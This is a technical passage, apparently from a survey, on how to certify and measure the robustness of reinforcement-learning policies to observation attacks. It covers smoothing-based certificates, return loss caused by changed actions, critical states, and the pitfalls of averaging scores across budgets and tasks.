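More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ but also blurs the differences between actions, so the best setting depends on the game. Wu and colleagues used noise of up to 1.0 on Freeway, where the policies tolerated it well, but recommend between 0.01 and 0.03 for Pong. On Freeway, increasing the noise steadily improved the certificates of SA-DQN and RADIAL but barely helped an ordinary DQN. On Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically for all the methods tested. Wu and colleagues say the policy is confident, for example,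 when the ball is flying towards the paddle.

The share of steps whose radius is at least $r$ is the *certified ratio*, the counterpart of ACR for smoothed policies. Unlike an ACR from interval bounds, it comes with a chance of error, because the averages can't be computed exactly. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and Q-values between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.012 for a one-sided confidence of 95%, which shrinks the radius in the example from 0.026 to 0.023. At a 5% chance of error per step, an episode of 1,000 steps could contain about 50 false certificates, so a guarantee for a whole episode needs a much lower chance of error at each step. Wu and colleagues also have to estimate the range of the Q-values from a sample of states, and they clip any output outside that range. The certificate applies to the policy with this clipping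 and averaging, not to the original network.

### Certified lower bounds on return

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. Smoothing gets around this by treating the whole episode as one function of the noise. The policy acts on a single noisy observation at each step, and the experimenter records the returns of many such episodes without an attacker. If the return reaches at least $C$ with probability $p$, then an attacker with an L2 budget of $\tau$ for the entire episode can't reduce that probability below

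$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

This result comes from the work on policy smoothing by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, and it allows for an attacker who reacts to earlier noise and actions. Wang and colleagues used it in 2025 to certify expected returns. They sort the $m$ recorded returns $r_1 \le \dots \le r_m$, calculate a lower bound $P_i$ on the probability of reaching each one under attack, and add up the steps between them:

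$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return under attack}] \ge r_1 P_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} (r_i - r_{i-1})\,P_i .$$

Suppose a noisy policy wins 95% of 10,000 one-point games of Pong. Allowing for sampling error, its true chance of winning is at least 93.6%, at 95% confidence. The certified chance of winning under attack is then 70% at $\tau/\sigma = 1$, 32% at 2 and 7% at 3. Wang and colleagues describe the same rapid fall in certified returns as the budget grows.

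These budgets also allow less change than they appear to. Changing every pixel by one grey level over 100 frames takes an episode budget of 3.3, as calculated earlier. Certifying the 70% against that attack would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.3, more than three times the full brightness range.

Wu and colleagues set a budget $\epsilon$ for each step instead, which adds up to $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps, and derive two bounds from it. One limits the mean return by its steepest possible decline:

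$$\text{mean under attack} \ge \text{mean without attack} - \frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{H} .$$

For 100 steps of one-point Pong with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the subtracted term is 1.6. A policy that wins 95% of its noisy games has a mean return of 0.9, so the bound is −0.7, close to the −1 it would get by losing every game. With the same numbers, the percentile bound guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile without an attack. That percentile is a win, since the policy loses only 5% of its noisy games, so it wins at least half its games under any such attack. The percentile bound was also much tighter in experiments on Pong and Freeway.

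Mu and colleagues object that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt to what happens during the episode. They also say that the method of Kumar and colleagues loses information by splitting the return into thresholds. Their own method, ReCePS, uses convex optimisation to find the lowest mean return among all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the noisy one. It works for both L1 and L2 budgets, and they report tighter L2 bounds than those of earlier methods.

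Wang and colleagues nevertheless returned to the threshold approach in 2025 and described its bound as tight. That description is well supported for a game with only two outcomes. Ignoring sampling error, the formula above turns a 95% chance of winning into a guarantee of at least 74% at $\tau/\sigma = 1$. A bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one distance that such an optimisation could use, guarantees only 62%. ReCePS can work with other distances, and its main advantage may be the wider choice of norms.

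Wu and colleagues also derive an absolute lower bound on the return of the policy that averages its Q-values. At each step they calculate which actions a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ could cause, then search all the resulting sequences, much as AWC does. This requires a deterministic environment, and the search can grow exponentially. For robustly trained policies, the bound often equalled the return under PGD, in which case no stronger attack could do more damage at those budgets. But on Pong, the bound was above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

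The table lists what each measure guarantees.

| Measure | Policy it applies to | Budget | Guarantee | Chance of error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | Original network | Per step | Action at certified steps | None |
| GWC | Original network | Per step | None | – |
| AWC | Original network | Per step | Return, in a deterministic game | None |
| CROP, certified radius | Q-values averaged over noise | Per step, L2 | Action at one step | Yes |
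| CROP, absolute bound | Q-values averaged over noise | Per step, L2 | Return, in a deterministic game | Yes |
| CROP, mean and percentile bounds | Acts on noisy observations | Per step, L2 | Mean or percentile of return | Yes |
| ReCePS | Acts on noisy observations | Whole episode, L1 or L2 | Mean return | Yes |
| CAMP | Acts on noisy observations | Whole episode, L2 | Mean return | Yes |

Smoothing lowers a policy's return even when nobody attacks, because the policy must always act on noisy observations. Wang and colleagues note that the certified return is often far below the same policy's return without noise. Training with noise of the same strength reduces this drop but doesn't directly increase the certified radius. Their training method, CAMP, therefore also widens the gap between the top two Q-values under noise. Adding this objective to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate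 its Q-values, so Wang and colleagues train a second network normally and train the first to imitate its choices.

For policies with discrete actions, Wang and colleagues report certified expected returns twice those of earlier training methods in the best case across their tasks. Even then, the certified return can be well below the return an ordinary policy earns without noise, so a fair comparison needs both returns, along with $\sigma$ and $\tau$.

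## The gap between changed actions and lost return

A policy can change hundreds of actions without losing any return, or lose a game by changing one. The flip rate does not capture this difference because it weights every changed action equally. An identity from reinforcement learning theory gives the return lost through each change and shows exactly how these losses add up to the total.

### Return loss as a sum over changed actions

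The *performance difference lemma*, an identity usually credited to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), compares the returns of any two policies. Here they are the tested policy $\pi$ with clean observations and the same policy under attack, which takes action $\pi(\nu(s))$ in state $s$.

Let $V$ and $Q$ be the clean policy's values, and follow an attacked episode. At each step, take the reward, add the discounted clean value of the next state and subtract the clean value of the current one:

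$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For a given state and action, the first two terms have an expected value of $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so the whole expression has an expected value equal to the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$. Now multiply each step's expression by $\gamma^t$ and add them up. Every later state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the rewards and the value of the first state remain:

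$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The left side is the discounted return under attack minus the clean one. For a deterministic policy, the advantage of its own preferred action is zero, so steps without a flip contribute nothing. The *cost* of a flip is the advantage of the new action with its sign reversed. Let $F_\gamma$ be the flip rate over the states visited under attack, with step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and let $\bar c$ be the average cost of a flip under the same weights. The discounted return loss is then

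$$L_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; F_\gamma\; \bar c .$$

The weights add up to 1 over an endless episode. If an episode ends, the steps that would have followed count as steps without a flip.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first factor is 100. If each flipped action loses 0.001 of return, an attack that flips 40% of actions reduces the policy's return by $100 \times 0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.04$. If each flipped action loses 5, an attack that flips 1% of actions reduces it by $100 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 5$. The second attack flips a fortieth as many actions but reduces return by 125 times as much.

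If every episode ends, the same argument works without discounting. The lost return is then the average number of changed actions per episode times the average return lost per changed action. This version suits published test scores, which are normally undiscounted.

The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues provides a check. In each state the policy can stay or move on to the next state. Moving on is correct in state 1, and staying is correct in states 2 and 3. A correct action earns a reward of 1, so every state has a clean value of 100. A wrong action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 100, or 99 after discounting, so it reduces the return by 1. The adversary displays state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when it is 2 or 3. Each mistake loses only 1, but the policy is now wrong at every step, so the formula gives a loss of $100 \times 1 \times 1 = 100$, its entire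 value. If the attack flipped only 1% of the actions, the policy would lose 1.

The loss from each flip is calculated as if the attack stopped there, but the losses still add up to exactly the return lost when the attack continues. The walking robot near the ledge shows why. Without discounting, its step towards the ledge lowers its expected return from 100 to 95, and the next flip lowers it from 95 to 5. The two losses, 5 and 90, add up to the 95 points that the robot loses in total. The second loss is so large because the first flip has already brought the robot to the edge.

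### Matching flips with their costs

The formula uses the attacked-episode flip rate because its expectation follows the attacked episode. Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives a second version for clean episodes:

$$L_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(Q^\nu(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - V^\nu(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $Q^\nu$ and $V^\nu$ are values under continued attack. The term is zero wherever the attack wouldn't change the action, so this version combines the action changes from clean episodes with losses in return calculated as if the attack continues.

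The door robot and the beam robot from the discussion of flip rates show the difference. Suppose each earns one undiscounted point for each step it walks beyond the door or along the beam.

| Robot | Flips in attacked episodes, with costs if the attack then stops | Flips in clean episodes, with costs if the attack continues | Return loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door robot | 79 flips costing 1 each, and a last one costing 0 | 1 flip costing 79 | 79 |
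| Beam robot | 1 flip costing 80 | 80 flips costing 1 each | 80 |

If the attack stopped after one flip, the door robot would open the door one step late and lose one point. But the robot never gets through while the attack continues, so the single flip in the clean episode accounts for all 79 lost points. The beam robot loses all 80 points because the first flip in an attacked episode ends the walk.

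Mixing the two versions gives wrong answers. An experimenter might record a clean episode, mark the states where an attack flips the action, and add up the lost return at those states using the policy's ordinary Q-values. The total would be 1 point for the door robot, which actually loses 79, and $80 + 79 + \dots + 1 = 3{,}240$ points for the beam robot, about forty times the most it can lose.

If the simulator can save and restore its state, the experimenter can directly measure how much return each flipped action loses. At each flip in an attacked episode, the experimenter continues once from the clean action and once from the flipped one, with clean observations in both cases, and compares the returns. Estimating the lost return from a DQN's Q-values takes much less computation, but those values estimate a discounted return, and DQN trains them to approximate the return of the best policy,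 which may differ from the tested one. To check whether the estimates are good enough, the experimenter can add them up and compare the total with the measured return loss.

### A bound based on the largest change in action

If the costs are unknown, one can assume the worst about them. Zhang and colleagues do this in a theorem that bounds the loss by the largest change a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change by total variation:

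$$\max_s \bigl[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\bigr] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr),$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}.$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the value under the worst attack and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is $\alpha = 2 \times 9{,}901R_{\max} = 19{,}802R_{\max}$. But rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ keep values between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can lower the value by more than $200R_{\max}$. The theorem is therefore informative only if the total variation stays below $200/19{,}802$, or about 1%, in every state.

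For a deterministic policy, any flip gives a total variation of 1, so a possible flip in one state, even a state the policy never visits, raises the theorem's bound to $19{,}802R_{\max}$, which is 99 times the largest possible loss. If no perturbation can flip the action in any state, the bound is correctly zero. The bound is the same for a policy with one harmless flip as for a policy that fails completely.

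Stochastic policies could in principle do better, because their action probabilities can change gradually. Zhang and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions of their PPO policies. For Walker2d, the bound was 31.6 for the ordinary policy and 0.098 for a robustly trained one. Since $D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, a KL divergence of 0.098 implies a total variation of at most 0.22. Even if that held in every state, the theorem's bound on the loss would be about $4{,}390R_{\max}$, which is 22 times the largest possible loss. The KL bound would have to be about 480 times smaller to bring the theorem's bound down to the largest possible loss.

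A more careful proof wouldn't tighten the theorem's bound much, because the loss in some environments comes close to it. In any state, the expected loss from a perturbation is at most the total variation times the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. That difference can reach $200R_{\max}$, and summing over steps multiplies it by another 100, which gives $20{,}000R_{\max}$ times the total variation. For example, suppose each safe step on a floor earns 1, but a trapdoor leads to a pit where each step earns −1 forever. If an attack gives the policy a 0.1% chance of choosing the trapdoor at each step, its value falls from 100 to 81.8. This loss of 18.2 is close to the theorem's limit of 19.8.

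The same floor shows that the published constant is slightly too small. With a 0.001% chance of choosing the trapdoor, the loss is 0.1998, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.1980. The first part of the proof averages a difference in rewards over the steps when it should sum it. The correct constant is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $20{,}000R_{\max}$ at this discount factor. The 1% correction has no practical effect on the conclusions above.

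The theorem is more useful as a reason for penalising changed actions in training. There Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum over all states with a sum over states from sampled episodes. For measurement, the stability of the Q-values gives a better bound. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change any Q-value by more than $\ell$. An action can then overtake the preferred one only if its clean Q-value is at most $2\ell$ lower. If the Q-values are exact for the tested policy, no flip can cost more than $2\ell$, and

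$$L_\gamma \le \frac{2\ell}{1-\gamma}\,F_\gamma .$$

With $\ell = 0.01$ and a flip rate of 10%, the loss is at most 0.2. Interval bounds can provide a value for $\ell$, but it has to hold at every state the policy might visit under attack. The argument also holds only if the Q-values describe returns. The SortRL network by Nie and colleagues has equally stable scores, but it learns them by imitating another policy, so a small difference between two scores doesn't imply a small difference in return.

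### Large action changes that cost little

Two attacks on MuJoCo policies allow a comparison between changing actions and lowering return. The MAD attack searches for the perturbation that changes the action most, while the RS attack searches for the one that leads to the lowest estimated return. The table gives results from Zhang and colleagues for ordinary policies, and both attacks use the same budget in each row.

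| Task | Algorithm | Clean return | Return under MAD | Return under RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| InvertedPendulum | DDPG | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 180 | 336 |
| Reacher | DDPG | −4.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 |

On Walker2d, the MAD attack lowered the return by 150 points and the RS attack lowered it by 3,706, about 25 times as much. The smaller loss is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and random noise left a return of 4,480, almost the same as MAD. The gap is even clearer on InvertedPendulum, where the pole stayed up for all 1,000 steps under MAD but fell almost at once under RS.

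Zhang and colleagues don't report how far either attack moved the actions, which limits what the comparison can show. If MAD found the largest possible changes, then large changes did almost no harm on Walker2d, and the RS attack succeeded by choosing more damaging changes that were no larger. But MAD is a local search and may have missed the largest changes. Reporting the average action distance under both attacks would settle this.

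The first explanation is plausible given how the Q-value changes near the best action. Suppose the robot's clean action is the best one available and the Q-value varies smoothly around it. The Q-value is then flat at that point, and moving the action by a small distance $x$ lowers it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ measures how sharply the Q-value curves in that direction. Moving a torque by 0.1 lowers the Q-value by 0.5 if $k$ is 100 and by 0.005 if $k$ is 1. The value of $k$ may be high for the torque on a leg that carries the robot's weight and low for the torque on a leg in the air. MAD's objective weights these changes according to the policy's own randomness and does not include $k$.

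On Hopper and Humanoid, MAD alone removed more than half of the return, so large action changes often reduce return substantially. On Ant and Reacher, MAD reduced return more than RS did, and the difference was larger than sampling error would explain. RS relies on a learned estimate of return, and when that estimate is poor, RS can do less harm than an attack that ignores return.

### Policies that keep changing without getting worse

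Harmless action changes also occur without an attack. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a DQN's preferred action changes during training. They compared the network before and after a single weight update, using game states from its stored experience, in 15 Atari games with three training runs each. The preferred action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a standard variant of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory.

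During DQN training, the agent's preferred action changes far more often than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues informally asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but they measured about one. At that rate, over the around ten million updates in DQN training, the preferred action changes roughly a million times in an average state.

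Late in training on Pong, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions, although the score had stopped improving. The performance difference lemma also applies here because it holds for any two policies. Suppose a game takes 2,000 decisions and the networks before and after an update disagree on 100 of them, or 5%. If their average scores differ by less than one point, each disagreement changes the score by less than 0.01 points on average. The real figure is uncertain because nobody directly compared the returns of two successive networks. The scores come from whole phases of training, and the states come from earlier play.

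Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value in every state a *null space*, and give several reasons why it can be large. A joystick movement may have no effect while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Duplicate actions explained little of the churn. Most changes were between actions with different effects, and making all 18 joystick actions available in every game hardly altered the rate. The gap between the two highest Q-values mattered more, and a training method that widens it reduced churn substantially.

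Churn shows that a policy can have many near-ties between action values and still play well, but it doesn't show that action changes caused by an attack would lower return as little. A training update isn't chosen to lower return, and it will mostly flip actions whose values are close. An attacker can search for the flips that lower return most.

Action changes that lose little return can still affect what happens in a game. Schaul and colleagues trained agents without the usual random exploratory actions, and many learned well because churn, the shift in an agent's preferred actions as its network updates, led them into new situations. When they also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

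An experimenter doesn't need an attack to look for decisions that have little effect on a trained policy's return. One way is to replace the policy's action with a default, such as repeating the previous action, wherever the gap between its best two Q-values is below a threshold. Raising the threshold until the return falls shows how many decisions can be replaced without lowering the return. The result depends on the default, and it doesn't measure the harm an attacker could do by choosing which action to substitute and when.

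### Critical states and timed attacks

At the other extreme, a few flips can lose a game if they come at the right moment. A state is *critical* if the worst action there costs a lot:

$$C(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In the Pong example at the start, $C(s)$ is 1 just before the ball passes the paddle and close to 0 half a second earlier. An attacker who can perturb only a few observations does best by waiting for states where $C(s)$ is high and a perturbation can produce the harmful action.

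Lin and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 with the attack that did full damage by perturbing only a quarter of the observations. It perturbs an observation only when the policy strongly prefers its best action to its worst. If every perturbation flipped an action and the episodes were equally long, each flip in this timed attack reduced return by four times as much, on average, as a flip in an attack on every observation. Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that plans a sequence of perturbations to steer the policy into a chosen state. The early flips in that sequence may not reduce return by themselves.

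On Breakout, the one-pixel attack by Qu and colleagues altered about six frames per game and lowered a DQN policy's score by 35 points per altered frame. If each frame stayed in the policy's input for four decisions, the attack could affect at most 24 decisions per game, so each changed action lost the policy at least 8.8 points on average. A single missed ball ends one of the player's five lives, and the policy loses all the points it would have scored with that life.

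The policy's preference is only a rough guide to $C(s)$. A PPO policy may give an action a probability of 99% because training rewarded it consistently, even if the alternatives are only slightly worse. Converting a DQN's Q-values into probabilities keeps their order, but the probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards and on how sharply the conversion separates the values. A rule based on preference also ignores how close the policy is to a disaster. In the example of the robot near the ledge, the first step towards the edge reduces the return by only 5, so an attacker who waits for mistakes that lose more return might never cause it.

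The average return lost per flip can hide a critical flip. Suppose an attack flips 401 actions in an episode, of which 400 each reduce the return by 0.001 and one reduces it by 5. That one flip accounts for 93% of the loss, but the average loss per flip is only about 0.013, which suggests a series of minor errors. Reporting the share of the loss that comes from the most damaging flips would reveal this. It would also help in choosing a remedy, since a backup controller that takes over in critical states could prevent most of the loss here but would not help the three-state policy, where every mistake reduces the return by the same amount.

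### Whether a harmless flip matters

If a flip costs no return, a robustness test could reasonably ignore it. Oikarinen and colleagues take this view and build it into their training method, RADIAL. They argue that switching to an equally good action under perturbation is not a problem. For each alternative action $y$, their penalty is

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot \max\bigl(0,\; \overline Q(s,y) - \underline Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\bigr),$$

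where $a$ is the chosen action, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of $y$ (or zero if it doesn't), and the bars mark the upper and lower bounds under perturbation. The second factor reflects how easily a perturbation could cause the flip, and the first reflects what the flip would cost. The product has the same structure as the loss formula, which multiplies the frequency of flips by their cost.

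For example, suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 0.50 and a perturbation can move any Q-value by up to 0.1. An alternative with a value of 0.49 gets a penalty of $0.01 \times 0.195 = 0.002$. An alternative with a value of 0.35 gets $0.15 \times 0.125 = 0.019$, almost ten times as much, although its range overlaps the chosen action's range far less.

SA-DQN, the method from Zhang and colleagues, omits the first factor, so its penalty depends only on the possible overlap. With the same bounds, the penalty is up to 0.19 for the near-tie and 0.05 for the clearly worse action, so SA-DQN penalizes the harmless flip more heavily. We can't tell from the test results which choice is better, because the two methods also compute their bounds differently.

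RADIAL's weighting has a weakness even if return is all that matters. Two actions with equal Q-values are interchangeable only if the attack then stops. For example, a robot might be able to reach its goal by a wide path or along the ledge, and earn 100 either way. Switching to the ledge loses no return by itself, but one more flip there loses 95 points, while the same flip on the wide path might lose 2. The lemma assigns the whole loss to the second flip, even though the first made it possible. An experimenter would have to compare the two paths by their values under continued attack, $Q^\nu$, to detect this.

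The broader objection is that the reward may leave out things people care about. A robot arm that jerks its way to the goal may earn as much reward as one that moves smoothly, while wearing out its joints faster. A delivery robot that passes a pedestrian at 5 centimetres may earn as much as one that keeps a metre away. People who work near a robot also need to predict what it will do, which is difficult if it takes a different route whenever the light changes. The return reflects these differences only if the designer includes them in the reward.

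### Changed behaviour in successful episodes

In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) measured such differences for robot arms. They tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on tasks from the simulated LIBERO benchmark. For each task, they compared successful episodes under normal conditions with successful episodes under seven kinds of change, such as a new camera position or sensor noise.

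OpenVLA-OFT learned through regression, which reduces the difference between predicted and recorded actions. π0.5 and VLANeXt use flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of actions. None of the three learned by trial and error from a reward, so although the study gives evidence that a success score can miss changes in behaviour, it doesn't measure how often this happens with policies trained by DQN or PPO.

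Higham and colleagues recorded how long each episode took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and how far the arm travelled. They measured *jerk* too, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and is high when a movement is abrupt. The table shows results for one group of ten tasks. Without any changes, π0.5 succeeded in 98.8% of episodes and VLANeXt in 99.2%. The last three columns give the median change over the ten tasks, measured in successful episodes.

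| Change | Model | Success rate | Duration | Jerk of the hand | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| Camera position | VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| Sensor noise | π0.5 | 93.2% | +13.6% | +6.6% | +3.5% |
| Sensor noise | VLANeXt | 87.5% | −1.9% | +3.9% | −1.4% |

When the camera was moved, the two models succeeded almost equally often, but π0.5's successful episodes became much slower and rougher. In one, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again before completing the task. In a group of longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded slightly more often with a changed background (96.9%) than with the original one (94.6%), but its joint jerk rose by 8.3%, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of the ten tasks.

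Moving the camera or adding sensor noise changes only what the policy observes. Changing the layout of the objects or the robot's starting position also alters the true state. A longer or rougher movement may then be the right response to a harder task, so the results for layout and starting position are weaker evidence of unwanted behaviour.

Across 63 combinations of model, task group and change, larger drops in success rate tended to go with larger increases in gripper movement (rank correlation 0.56), duration (0.52) and average hand jerk (0.43). The reported significance of these correlations is probably overstated, because the 63 combinations share the same few models and tasks. Still, a falling success rate is a useful warning that the policy may behave differently even when it succeeds, though it doesn't show how differently.

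Looking only at successful episodes also creates a selection effect. When a new camera position causes 30% of episodes to fail, those that still succeed may be the easier ones, so comparing them with nearly all the normal episodes can understate the change in behaviour. Higham and colleagues found that some changes made successful behaviour more uniform. With different lighting, for example, the spread in gripper movement fell by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt in one group of tasks. They suggest that the robot may normally recover from some bad grasps but fail to recover when conditions change, so that only runs without a bad grasp succeed. Pairing each altered episode with a normal one from the same starting position and random seed would help separate the selection effect from a real change in behaviour.

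Whether slower success counts as a loss depends on how the return is defined. Suppose a task gives a single reward of 1 on completion, and a perturbation extends it from 100 steps to 122.5 on average, the increase seen for π0.5. The undiscounted return stays at 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return falls from 0.366 for an episode of 100 steps to 0.292 for one of 122.5, a loss of 20%.

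## Combining results over budgets, tasks and training runs

An experimenter measures each return under attack for one trained policy, on one task, with one attack and one budget. To claim that one training method is more robust than another, the experimenter has to combine many of these returns, and the way they are combined can change which method ranks higher.

### Return as a function of the budget

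A *robustness curve* plots a policy's return under attack against the budget $\epsilon$, starting from the clean return at $\epsilon = 0$. On HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues tested ordinary PPO, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO (PPO trained with their RADIAL method) at two budgets, using the MAD attack:

| Policy | Return at 0.075 | Return at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,179 | 1,483 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,480 | 4,009 |
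| SA-PPO | 4,179 | 4,173 |

Doubling the budget from 0.075 to 0.15 reverses the order of the two policies. The ordinary policy's curve starts high but drops steeply between these budgets, while SA-PPO's starts lower and stays almost flat. Someone who tested only at 0.075 might conclude that robust training had made the policy worse.

If returns change linearly between the two tested budgets, ordinary PPO has the highest return up to a budget of about 0.091, RADIAL-PPO from there to about 0.124, and SA-PPO above that. RADIAL-PPO would then be the best choice for some intermediate budgets, even though it comes second at both tested ones. The crossing points also depend on the attack, and a stronger attack than MAD might lower ordinary PPO's return at a smaller budget.

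The budget used in training also affects the shape of the return curve, which is flat up to the policy's smallest robust radius. Nie and colleagues enlarge that radius by widening the gap between the top two action scores, but only until the gap reaches a threshold chosen for the training loss. A test that stops at the training budget may therefore miss the point where the return starts to fall.

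### Averaging over a range of budgets

The area under the curve, divided by the width of the tested range, gives an average return:

$$\bar J = \frac{1}{\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1}\int_{\epsilon_1}^{\epsilon_2} J(\pi,\nu_\epsilon)\, d\epsilon ,$$

where $\nu_\epsilon$ is the attack at budget $\epsilon$. The result depends heavily on where the range ends. With straight lines between the HalfCheetah results, the averages are:

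| Policy | Average from 0.075 to 0.10 | Average from 0.075 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,563 | 3,331 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,402 | 4,245 |
| SA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,176 |

Ordinary PPO ranks first over the shorter range and RADIAL-PPO ranks first over the longer one. If the same lines continued beyond 0.15, SA-PPO would rank first over any range ending above about 0.17. An experimenter could therefore make any of the three methods rank first by choosing where the range ends.

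Adding up the returns at the tested budgets is simpler than computing the area under the return curve, but the sum also depends on how the budgets are spaced. Testing at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15 gives three quarters of the weight to very small perturbations. The area corrects for this spacing but still weights every budget in the range equally. If the experimenter knows how often disturbances of each size occur, those frequencies are better weights. Otherwise it is safer to publish the whole curve.

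An average can also hide a collapse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 simulated robot tasks, using 22 kinds of perturbation at three severities each. One model, TBD-VLA, succeeded in 38.8% of episodes when instructions were ambiguous and 36.0% when readings of the robot's own position were missing. The averages are similar, but the three severities look very different:

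| Perturbation of TBD-VLA | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 38.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Missing position readings | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |

However, the severities for missing readings don't form a single scale. The mild setting drops 10% of the readings and repeats the previous value, while the other two drop 50% and 100% and substitute zeros. Some of the collapse may come from the zeros themselves.

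### Relative loss, retention ratio and normalised score

Returns from different tasks have different units, so they have to be rescaled before anyone can average them. Let $J$ be the clean return and $J_\nu$ the return under attack. Three formulas are common:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{J - J_\nu}{J}, \qquad \text{retention ratio} = \frac{J_\nu}{J}, \qquad \text{normalised score} = 100\,\frac{J_\nu - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} .$$

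The relative loss and the retention ratio add up to 1, so they always rank policies the same way. The min-max normalised score uses two reference returns, often those of a random policy and an expert. These are the same for every policy on the task, so a policy's clean return doesn't affect its score.

Three models in the study by Chen and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Success rates run from 0 to 100, so if those limits are the references, the normalised score equals the success rate under perturbation.

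| Model | Clean success | Success under perturbation | Loss in points | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% |

AVA-VLA has the highest normalised score, and OpenVLA-OFT has the highest retention ratio. UniVLA loses the fewest points, mainly because its score without perturbation was lower.

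The difference in retention between AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT is also too small to mean much. The success rates under perturbation come from 13,200 episodes per model, but the clean rates come from only 200. If OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded in two more clean episodes, its retention ratio would have dropped to 52.0%, below AVA-VLA's, with no change in its success rate under perturbation.

The retention ratio causes a more serious error when a policy scores poorly even without an attack. The Hopper policy that could hardly move after training under constant attack kept 3.6 of its 6.1 points, or 59%, while the ordinary policy kept 734 of 3,168, or 23%. The ratio would therefore rank the policy that hardly moves above the ordinary one. Normalising with the reference returns that *RobustRLlib* uses for Hopper, −20.27 and 3,234.3, reverses this ranking, giving 0.7 for the policy that hardly moves and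 23.2 for the ordinary one.

Negative returns make ratios meaningless. The DDPG policy for Reacher fell from −4.4 to −27.9 under the strongest attack, so its "retention ratio" is 634%. Adding 30 points to every episode would change the returns to 25.6 and 2.1 and the ratio to 8%, without changing the robot's behaviour. The normalised score would stay the same if the reference returns also rose by 30, because the constant cancels.

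Some policies score below the lower reference. For HalfCheetah, the references are a random policy's return of −280.18 and an expert's return of 12,135. The ordinary policy that ran backwards under a learned adversary had a return of −660, which gives a score of −3.1. Rounding negative scores up to zero would make it look as good as a random policy, so *RobustRLlib* leaves scores unclipped. Pong has a minimum return, so two policies that both lose every point get the same score whatever formula is used.

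The upper reference determines how much each task counts in an average. Suppose method A's return is 400 higher than method B's on Hopper but 1,000 lower on HalfCheetah. With the references above, A's score is 12.3 points higher on Hopper and 8.1 points lower on HalfCheetah, so A wins on average. If we replace HalfCheetah's expert return with 5,566, the clean return of Oikarinen and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy, A's score on that task is 17.1 points lower than B's, and B wins on average.

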